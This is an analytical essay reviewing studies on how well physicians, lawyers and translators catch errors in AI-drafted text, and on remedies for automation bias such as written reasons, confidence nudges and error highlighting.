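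Physicians who start from an AI draft may keep little of it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) compared drafts with the replies that 100 physicians sent at a Dutch university hospital. Of 919 replies, 529 (58%) began from the draft. By one measure of shared wording, 302 of these matched less than a tenth of the draft. The other 227, a quarter of all replies, kept most of it, with a median overlap of 86% by a second measure.

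The two measures don't agree well. On the second, the 302 replies that supposedly didn't use the draft still scored 58%, compared with 16% for replies begun from a blank page, so some physicians probably kept more of the draft than the first measure suggests. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say that their results imply safe use, but they measured how much text changed and how long it took, not whether the replies were correct.

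Drafts also seem to affect length and tone. In the Dutch hospital, replies that kept much of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that when physicians in San Diego had drafts, they also wrote longer replies, spent more time reading, and spent no less time replying. In the examples from this study that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance.

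### What Dartmouth simulated

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection, 146,000 patient messages and the replies clinicians sent. They report that the hospital network was not an early adopter and could not use their models for live messages, although Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the patient portal as one "that uses AI to draft responses".

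The researchers used about 144,000 of the exchanges to train models, then had several models draft replies to a few hundred test messages. A separate model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. The messages were mostly real, but the drafts came later and the editing was simulated, so the study can't show which errors clinicians would have left in.

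By this estimate, the best models would reduce editing by about 25%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. So a low score doesn't mean a draft is bad, because two competent clinicians can answer the same message very differently.

If clinicians working independently share so little content, physicians who keep most of a draft, as in the Dutch hospital with its 86% overlap, are probably sending different replies from the ones they would have written alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies measured overlap differently and physicians may choose drafts that already say what they had in mind. The different replies also aren't necessarily worse.

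Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of the drafts that three small models produced without special guidance, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. This difference could matter for safety. In an example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone who only checked whether the draft's advice was accurate might never ask about pregnancy.

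### Why low use doesn't mean good checking

Clinicians can reject most drafts and still miss errors in the ones they keep. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them with a serious error, and clinicians use only 200 because they dislike the style of the rest. If style is unrelated to accuracy, about 20 of those 200 have a serious error. If clinicians miss two-thirds of these, as in Biro's simulation, about 13 patients receive a reply with a serious error. That is 1.3% of all drafts but 6.7% of the drafts clinicians used.

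Fewer errors would get through if clinicians chose drafts for their accuracy. If only five of the 200 were flawed, clinicians who missed errors at the same rate would let through about three. But style may affect their choice, since physicians in the New York study favoured shorter drafts and support staff favoured more empathetic ones. A physician might reject a correct long draft and keep a flawed short one.

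The logs also don't show whether clinicians were right to discard the other drafts. If most of those drafts were sound, low use could partly reflect algorithm aversion. It could also be sensible, because a physician who needs to write only two sentences may finish sooner without reading a longer draft first. To find out, a hospital would have to check samples of both the discarded drafts and the replies that staff sent.

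### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of an AI note-taker at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The software listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians. The physicians checked 356 of their own drafts for four types of error. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, with 5 meaning a risk of serious and imminent harm.

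| Type of error | Drafts affected (of 356) | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out information the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Made up something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongly included or misattributed part of the conversation | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Wording or omissions that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained an error this serious.

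These physicians knew they were looking for errors, so their ratings are better evidence about the drafts than about everyday checking. The physicians may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many errors remained in the final notes.

The software's vendor supplied figures for 960 notes, in which physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. If those notes were no better than the ones in the sample, seven or eight of them contained a serious error. But physicians probably left some notes unchanged because the drafts were good, so the real number may be lower.

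As in Biro's simulation, the amount of editing is a poor sign of how carefully someone checked. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes with editing data. Presumably most of the changes were to style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews in which clinicians described removing repetition and informal wording because a note "shouldn't read like a transcript".

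### Who corrected the dictated notes

Evidence from dictated notes seems more encouraging. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record* that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. They don't say who reviewed the notes.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which covers 217 notes that physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the recording.

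| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcription | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came before the physicians reviewed anything. The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The errors that reached the physicians were probably harder to spot, so this doesn't prove that physicians are worse at checking. But AI note-takers typically send the draft straight to the clinician, so a hospital that uses one can't assume that review will work as well as it did here.

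When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians who signed these notes had probably skimmed them or not read them at all.

An error can remain in a machine-written draft because nobody checked that part (absent review) or because someone checked it and approved the error anyway (failed review). Automation bias can contribute to both, since people may skip a check because they trust the machine. Anchoring can explain only failed review, because a draft can't influence the judgement of someone who hasn't read it. Time pressure or a bad procedure can cause absent review without either bias.

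### Why omissions are harder to spot

A reviewer can compare a false statement with what they remember, but O'Kane and colleagues point out that finding an omission requires recognising that something is absent. In one of Zhou's examples, a physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", leaving what still looked like an ordinary prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the words back.

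Zhou's counts modestly support the idea that omissions survive review more often than additions. The signed notes had 4.7% as many missing words or phrases as the software's transcriptions, and 3.7% as many added ones. The difference is small, and the counts include many trivial errors.

The problem is probably worse with AI note-takers. Unlike a transcription, which should contain every word of the recording, a clinical note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation. The reviewer has to judge whether each missing detail matters, and the draft doesn't list what was left out. The reviewer also has to rely on memory. In the Davis pilot, physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit. In Zhou's study, the median time between a note's return and the physician's signature was almost a day, and one note was signed after 146 days.

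Invented sentences can be more dangerous than omissions, though. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 44% of invented sentences were classed as potentially causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Inventions also rated worse in the Davis data, where 22% were rated 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have documented many failures involving AI drafts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, lists ten invented cases in that dispute.

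Both lawyers could have caught the invented cases. According to the court's ruling, Steven Schwartz, who did the research, could not find one of them. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up the cases.

Schwartz's reasoning fits automation bias, since he had evidence against the machine's answer and explained it away. LoDuca trusted a longtime colleague and did not review the citations. ChatGPT certainly caused the errors, because the lawyers would hardly have invented the same cases themselves. But the errors don't show anchoring, since an invented case can reach a court just because nobody looks it up.

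Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with drafting. Both said their rulings had gone out before their office's usual review.

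If the judges' accounts are right, these drafts were issued without review, which is a failure of process whether a person or a machine wrote them. The incidents can't show whether the judges would have caught the errors by following their normal procedure. Lawyers in the cases did notice the errors, so it was at least possible to find them.

The consultancy Deloitte Australia wrote a report, for about A$440,000, on a government computer system that helps enforce rules for welfare recipients. After the government published it in 2025, an academic noticed references to works that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report, removed an invented quotation from a court judgment, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of the fee. This failure is harder to classify because it isn't publicly clear who had checked the references, if anyone did. Several people may have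 read the argument closely and assumed that someone else had checked the footnotes.

The type of error can give some clue about how a draft was checked. Searching for an invented case will normally reveal the problem, but a lawyer will catch a false quotation from a real case only by opening the judgment and looking for the words. Among the 50 newest entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 18 involved lawyers in private or public practice other than prosecutors. Of these, 13 included at least one invented case, and four listed only false quotations. So in most of the 18 entries, either nobody looked up the citation or someone explained away the result, as Schwartz did.

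Another 28 of the 50 involved people representing themselves, who may have had no lawyer to review the draft. One of the remaining entries concerned an arbitrator in Québec, whose award a court annulled because it relied on nonexistent authorities. Only some of these incidents involve the kind of professional review that the experiments tested.

### Counting failures without a denominator

Hospital logs record the number of drafts but rarely show which ones were wrong. Incident databases list errors but not the total number of drafts people reviewed, including those they corrected, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

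Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and filings in which a lawyer corrected the draft in time.

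Very different rates of checking could produce the same count. Let *F* be the number of filings that people draft with AI, *e* the share of drafts with an invented authority, *u* the share of those in which the reviewer leaves it in, and *d* the share of surviving cases that a court notices and writes about. Then

number of decisions = *F* × *e* × *u* × *d*.

If *e* is 10% and *d* is 40%, 2,000 decisions could come from a million filings in which lawyers catch nearly all the inventions (undercorrection of 5%) or from 100,000 filings in which they miss half (undercorrection of 50%).

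Researchers have some evidence about *e*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though the tools retrieve documents before answering. But these rates are for single answers rather than court filings, and not every hallucination is an invented case. The other quantities are even less certain. The database could be growing because more people use AI, or because judges and opposing lawyers look harder for fabrications, even if lawyers have become better at checking.

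The incidents that become public also tend to involve errors that are easy to prove, such as citing a case or a book that doesn't exist. If a lawyer keeps a weak argument because the draft made it sound natural, or a consultant keeps a slightly misleading summary, the client may never find out. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent mistakes that a quick search would have caught, and so overrepresent drafts that nobody reviewed.

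## Which remedies have been tested

A rule that someone must look up every citation addresses missing review, and would probably have stopped most of the invented cases that reached courts. It is harder to prevent mistakes that a reviewer reads and approves. To reduce these, researchers have tried making reviewers explain their decisions, showing them how reliable each suggestion is, marking likely errors, and placing the AI's comments next to the text.

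A good remedy reduces undercorrection without greatly increasing overcorrection. A warning so alarming that people reject everything would eliminate undercorrection, but it would also make them reject correct text. The time a remedy takes also matters, because most people use drafts to save time.

### Writing down a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested written reasons in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. Four were meant to be sound, and the other four each had a different planted flaw:

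| Flaw | What the suggestion did | Main reasons students gave for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references | The theory didn't fit their argument |
| Decontextualisation | Recommended an irrelevant source of data | It didn't suit the project, or was "unnecessary" |
| Invalid inference | Drew the wrong conclusion from a possible result | The logic was wrong |
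| Genre mismatch | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section | It didn't suit a proposal, or was "unnecessary" |

In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
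| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time to decide, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time to decide, everyone else | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Undercorrection fell by 24 percentage points. Overcorrection went from 19% to 14%, a difference that could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the students just became more suspicious of the AI. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws.

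Fewer students accepted all eight suggestions, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement. The other students accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions when they only had to decide and 30% when they also had to give a reason.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people were discouraged from making corrections when they had to supply the correct value themselves. But this requirement added work only when they rejected a suggestion. Tao's students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting was no longer the easier choice.

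Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took about 176 seconds longer over eight suggestions, or 22 seconds each. If 10% of suggestions were flawed and writing reasons had the same effect, reviewing 1,000 suggestions would take about six hours longer and stop 24 more errors, or 15 minutes per error. If only 1% were flawed, stopping each additional error would take about two and a half hours, which could be worthwhile when checking drug doses but hardly when checking commas.

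#### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or, about a made-up theory, "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the AI's explanation that a change would improve the flow. Some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion, which could reflect careful judgement or a wish to finish.

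Of the students who rejected the fabricated theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. Only 14 students who rejected it questioned whether it was true. One had tried to verify the theory and thought the journal's name sounded made up. All these rejections count as successes in the trial, but a student who rejects a fabricated theory because it contradicts their argument might accept one that supports it.

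Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to having to articulate a reason. Their trial can't establish this, as they partly acknowledge, because writing a reason also takes time and the request may hint that some suggestions are bad. A hint alone would probably have made students reject more sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. To test the effect of time, they propose a group that has to write something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

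Writing a reason also doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Some of the students who recognised the fabrication already knew enough about theories of learning to see that it was wrong. If such students benefit most, the remedy could widen the gap between strong and weak reviewers. The researchers couldn't check this because the activity was anonymous.

#### The missing comparison with "accept all"

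Commercial writing tools often list their suggestions and offer to apply them all. A third group of 62 students could likewise accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. About 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues infer that requiring separate decisions does not in itself make people more critical.

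But a configuration error prevented students who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers couldn't tell how many flawed suggestions this group would have accepted. Separate decisions might have helped students who were willing to reject something, even if they made no difference to those who accepted everything. The trial shows that adding reasons to separate decisions helps, but it doesn't show how much separate decisions, with or without reasons, improve on the usual "accept all" button.

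Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the 65% and 41% figures aren't estimates for ordinary use. The students also weren't graded on the activity, and nobody assessed whether the revised proposals were better.

#### Other ways to slow people down

Requiring a written reason is one kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Tao and colleagues took the idea from *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Tao and colleagues, people adopted the AI's suggestions more critically when the suggestions were delayed or when people had to ask for them.

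Those steps, like committing to an answer first, come before the person sees the suggestion. They give people a chance to form their own view, whereas writing a reason makes them examine a suggestion they have already read. A delay would be easy to add to a tool that offers a diagnosis or a label. It is less suited to post-editing, where the editor can't begin without the draft and may just wait for it to appear. An editor could give reasons for only the riskiest sentences in a draft.

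### Warnings that depend on the case

General warnings are cheap, but they don't tell the reviewer where to look. Tao's students all saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who only had to accept or reject still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. (No group worked without the note, so it may have helped a little.)

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific warning with 72 physicians. All had training in using AI, but in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, such training had not prevented flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores. The 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate,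 clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw a two-part "nudge".

The first part reported how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The researchers call this figure an anchoring cue because they wanted it to set physicians' expectations. The figure was the same for every case, so physicians couldn't use it to tell which recommendations were wrong.

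The second part was a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 95, 90 and 85 would average 90 and produce an orange light.

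Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be quite small. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the registration, the cues were to appear only when a physician opened the recommendation panel, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

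The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, which leaves open how the nudge affected flawed and sound recommendations separately. Two possibilities show why this matters:

| | Effect on flawed cases | Effect on sound cases | Average in the trial (half flawed) | Average if 10% were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on sound cases | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Makes physicians distrust some sound advice | +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

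Both rows match the trial's result, but in the second row the nudge would make physicians perform worse on average once most recommendations were sound. The first row might be closer to the truth, because a traffic light can show red for bad advice without making physicians doubt good advice, though that depends on how often the light is right.

The nudge also relies on physicians trusting a second automated opinion about the first. In the trial, people had inserted the errors into the recommendations, and three capable models may have found them easy to spot. The models might be worse at spotting errors ChatGPT makes on its own, particularly if all three are wrong in the same way. One of the three was from the same GPT-5.1 family as the model that wrote the advice. If all three are confidently wrong, a green light could make the error more convincing.

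The trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, since physicians saw either both or neither. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it gave them information about the specific case. Testing each part alone would settle this and show whether a hospital could get the same benefit by displaying only an accuracy figure.

### Marking likely errors in a translation

Highlighting applies the same idea to words and phrases. A program marks the parts of a draft that it predicts are wrong, so that the editor can concentrate on them.

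*QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators, though only 24 took part in the main comparison. Six of the others made reference edits beforehand, and 12 judged quality afterwards. The 24 edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. For each language, three translators worked in each of four conditions:

- They saw no highlights.
- They saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
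- They saw highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked.
- They saw highlights where the translation system itself had been uncertain.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who used highlights were slower with them than they later were without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that translators may need to look up a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

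Overall quality ratings also differed little. But the researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the texts, for example by negating statements or inverting numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without. Most translators nevertheless said afterwards that highlights had not helped them find errors, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

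van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, had eight professionals edit news and medical texts from English into Dutch. Each translator edited two texts in each condition. One set of highlights came from a program that estimates translation quality. Another marked every place where a language model would have changed the draft. In the fourth condition, translators also saw the model's proposed correction when they moved the mouse over a highlight, and could insert it with a click.

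| | No highlights | Quality program's highlights | Language model's highlights | Highlights with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in | 37.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Translators' rating of accuracy (out of 5) | – | 2.75 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Marked passages edited, or corrections accepted | – | 48% | 53% | 49% |

(The counts printed with the error rates don't match them. The percentages fit 32 errors per condition, which is also what the design implies.)

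Neither highlights nor corrections significantly improved average speed or overall quality. Six of the eight translators thought the corrections had made them faster, and seven thought their translations had improved. An experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the translators' impressions aren't good evidence of one. Their views of accuracy were also unreliable by at least one measure, since they rated the language model's highlights as more accurate than the quality program's, which better matched other translators' edits.

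Highlights reduced the number of serious errors, although five translators said the highlights made no difference to spotting them. Adding corrections didn't reduce the number further, but the difference between 9.4% and 15.6% is only two errors. Corrections are also machine suggestions, and an editor could accept a bad one. Individual translators accepted between 27% and 77% of the corrections, but these rates don't show who chose well because many corrections only changed style.

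The percentages of highlighted passages that translators edited don't measure overcorrection either, because a translator might change a marked phrase that was already good or correctly ignore one. Three of the eight translators said the highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to find and remove false ones.

### Whether highlights draw attention from unmarked errors

Van Tellingen and colleagues' results can't show what happens to errors that the program misses. Their quality program found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and the language model found 10. The researchers added the missing highlights by hand, so every planted error was marked in the highlighted conditions.

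*QE4PE* offers some evidence about the unmarked text. It measured how much translators without highlights edited the same passages that others saw marked, so editing can be compared inside and outside the highlights. The ranges below cover the three types of highlight, and the figures for unmarked text are calculated from the study's published ratios.

| Share of characters edited | Italian, highlights hidden | Italian, highlights shown | Dutch, highlights hidden | Dutch, highlights shown |
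|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a highlight | 11–18% | 25–37% | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Passages without one | 3–4% | 8–14% | 11–12% | 6–8% |

The Dutch figures are what we would expect if highlights drew attention away from the rest of the text. Translators who saw highlights edited the marked passages about as much as those who didn't, but edited unmarked passages much less. The Italian translators edited both marked and unmarked passages more when they saw highlights. With only three people in each condition, a few unusually active or reluctant editors could produce either pattern. Fewer changes to unmarked text also don't prove that translators missed errors there, since some of the extra changes made by translators without highlights may have been matters of taste.

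In Taib and colleagues' mammogram study, readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was about 45% lower with its prompts than without them. An editor could similarly take a missing highlight to mean that a sentence is safe.

Highlights might still do more good than harm. If a program marks a share *m* of the errors, and an editor corrects a share *a* of the marked errors and *b* of the unmarked ones, then

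share of errors corrected = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Translators in Van Tellingen's study corrected 62.5% of planted errors without highlights and about 91% when a highlight marked them. Suppose highlights reduced detection of unmarked errors by the same proportion as in Taib's study, from 62.5% to about 34%. A program that marked 11 of every 16 errors would still raise the share of all errors corrected to 73%, but one that marked only a third would lower it to 53%. Whether highlights help therefore depends heavily on how many errors the program finds.

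This calculation counts all errors equally, but the errors a program misses may be the hardest for people to see, or the most dangerous. To find out, researchers could plant errors, leave some unmarked, and compare how often people correct the same unmarked errors with and without highlights elsewhere in the text.

### Comments tied to a passage

Another approach changes where feedback appears. A chatbot asked to check a document for inconsistent verb tenses may return a list in a separate window, leaving the writer to find each sentence. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) built a tool that attaches each comment to the passage it concerns. "Anchored" here means attached to the text and is unrelated to the anchoring effect.

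The tool stores some of the surrounding words with each comment so it can still find the right passage if the same phrase appears elsewhere or the writer edits nearby text. In a controlled comparison with a chat window, writers using the attached comments made more targeted revisions and felt more control over the text and more ownership of it. They also needed more mental effort.

Lou and colleagues suggest that this design can reduce over-reliance. It might, because seeing the original words beside the comment may help the writer judge whether the comment is right. But a writer can make a precise revision based on a wrong comment and feel in control while doing so. More effort isn't evidence of better checking either, as the time people spent on other tasks has shown. Attached comments also mark some passages but not others, so they could have the same drawback as highlights.

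### Which remedies have the best evidence

Written reasons have the strongest evidence because Tao and colleagues randomly assigned them and measured both undercorrection and overcorrection, but the result comes from a single course in which half the suggestions were flawed. The 2021 experiment on delays and requests supports interrupting quick acceptance more generally, without showing that written reasons help.

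I would put the physicians' nudge second, but "second" here refers to the evidence for a combined accuracy figure and traffic light.

 Its trial was randomised and involved professionals, but its one overall score can't rule out harm on sound cases.

Error highlighting comes third. Two studies of professional translators found that it helped them correct serious planted errors, but both were small, and neither established how translators handle errors the program fails to highlight. These studies are still the most directly relevant evidence for post-editing, because written reasons and the nudge were not tested on translators.

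Having people commit to their own answer first has had mixed results. The one bonus for checking that was tested had no clear effect, and the trials of physicians trained in AI had no untrained group for comparison. Comments linked to specific passages have the weakest support as a remedy for automation bias. The evidence for them is more targeted revisions and a stronger sense of control, which doesn't show that writers accept fewer wrong suggestions.

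## What the evidence means for professionals who sign off drafts

When a professional signs an AI draft, the client or patient assumes that the review has made it safer. Whether it has depends on how many errors the reviewer removes and how many they add. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *m* the share of those that the reviewer fails to correct (undercorrection), and *o* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. Then

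error rate after review = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *o*.

Here *o* covers only the harmful part of overcorrection, because replacing a good sentence with another good one adds no error.

Suppose a machine writes 1,000 drafts and 5% are flawed. If the reviewer misses two-thirds of the flawed drafts and spoils 2% of the sound ones, about 33 flawed drafts remain and the reviewer adds 19. That makes 52 flawed drafts after review, up from 50. The total would stay at 50 if the reviewer spoiled about 1.75% of the sound drafts. These numbers are illustrative, although the two-thirds miss rate is close to that of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

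The break-even point depends heavily on how good the machine is:

| Share of drafts flawed | Break-even *o* if the reviewer misses two-thirds | Break-even *o* if the reviewer misses one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 1.75% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.34% | 0.67% |

If a machine gets 1% of drafts wrong and a reviewer misses two-thirds of the errors, the reviewer fixes about one draft in 300. A reviewer who spoils sound drafts more often than that adds more errors than they remove, and someone who rewrites freely for style could easily do so.

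The severity of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose five of the 50 original errors could seriously harm someone. A reviewer who catches four of those and 13 trivial ones, but adds 19 typos, leaves 52 errors, one of them dangerous. If the reviewer instead catches 17 trivial errors and adds the same 19 typos, the total is still 52, but all five dangerous errors remain.

The amount of editing a draft needs is a poor guide to its danger. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026), seven cancer specialists in Germany checked 50 plain-language reports drafted by a Llama model, two versions for each of 25 cases. The specialists mostly expected the drafts to need little editing (median rating 2 out of 5). Yet five of the 25 drafts in one version, and ten in the other, had at least one error that could harm a patient.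 Some of these errors would take seconds to fix if the reviewer noticed them, such as a recommendation for a drug that wasn't indicated for the patient, which the model had copied from an example in its instructions.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly mentions automation bias in its rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

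These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that provide or use AI already have a separate duty to help their staff learn about it. Many drafting tools will never fall under Article 14 because their uses, such as translating a product description, are not normally high-risk.

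Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since warnings didn't stop Skitka's or Tao's students from following bad advice. Article 14 requires suitable interface tools as well, so regulators could ask for more than a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. For instance, a provider can design a good screen, but the employer decides how many drafts each person reviews.

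Translators have a voluntary standard, ISO 18587, which becomes binding when a contract requires it. It describes post-editing as checking accuracy as well as improving readability. It defines "revision" as comparing a translation with its source, and "verification" as a project manager confirming that the specifications have been met. The check it lists after post-editing is final verification, so the post-editor may be the only person who compares the text with the source.

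DIN (2026), the German standards body, is taking comments on a draft replacement until 11 November 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation", so the experts seem to have got the wider title they originally wanted. Crossley reports that the revision adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

Lawyers who sign filings in US federal civil cases certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a judge can penalise those who have not. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is non-binding advice on how existing rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify checking less. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the opinion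 also describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target".

The objection is a good one. Experience is also hard to interpret, because a lawyer who has never noticed a mistake may have used a reliable tool or may have checked badly. Experience is better evidence when it comes from a test, such as comparing a sample of the tool's contract summaries with the contracts.

Doctors mostly have guidance from the bodies that license them. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. They should check AI output for accuracy "as far as is reasonably practicable" before using it or adding it to a patient's records. If they don't follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, they should record why. If they follow a recommendation, they should record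 that AI influenced the decision, but they normally don't have to explain why they followed it.

American guidance has a milder version of the same imbalance. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, says physicians should be prepared to explain why they followed the AI, but should document why they departed from it.

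Asking doctors to record why they overruled a machine is sensible, but it makes rejecting a draft more work than accepting it, which seemed to discourage corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment. For important decisions, a hospital could instead ask for a one-line reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the draft, as Tao and colleagues did.

### Whether working conditions allow a real review

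A duty to check drafts means little if the schedule leaves no time for it. Suppose a doctor has 30 minutes to approve 40 drafted replies, or 45 seconds each. A proper check, which means reading the patient's message, the chart and the draft, might take 90 seconds. The doctor could then properly check only 20 replies, and the other 20 would carry the same approval without a proper check.

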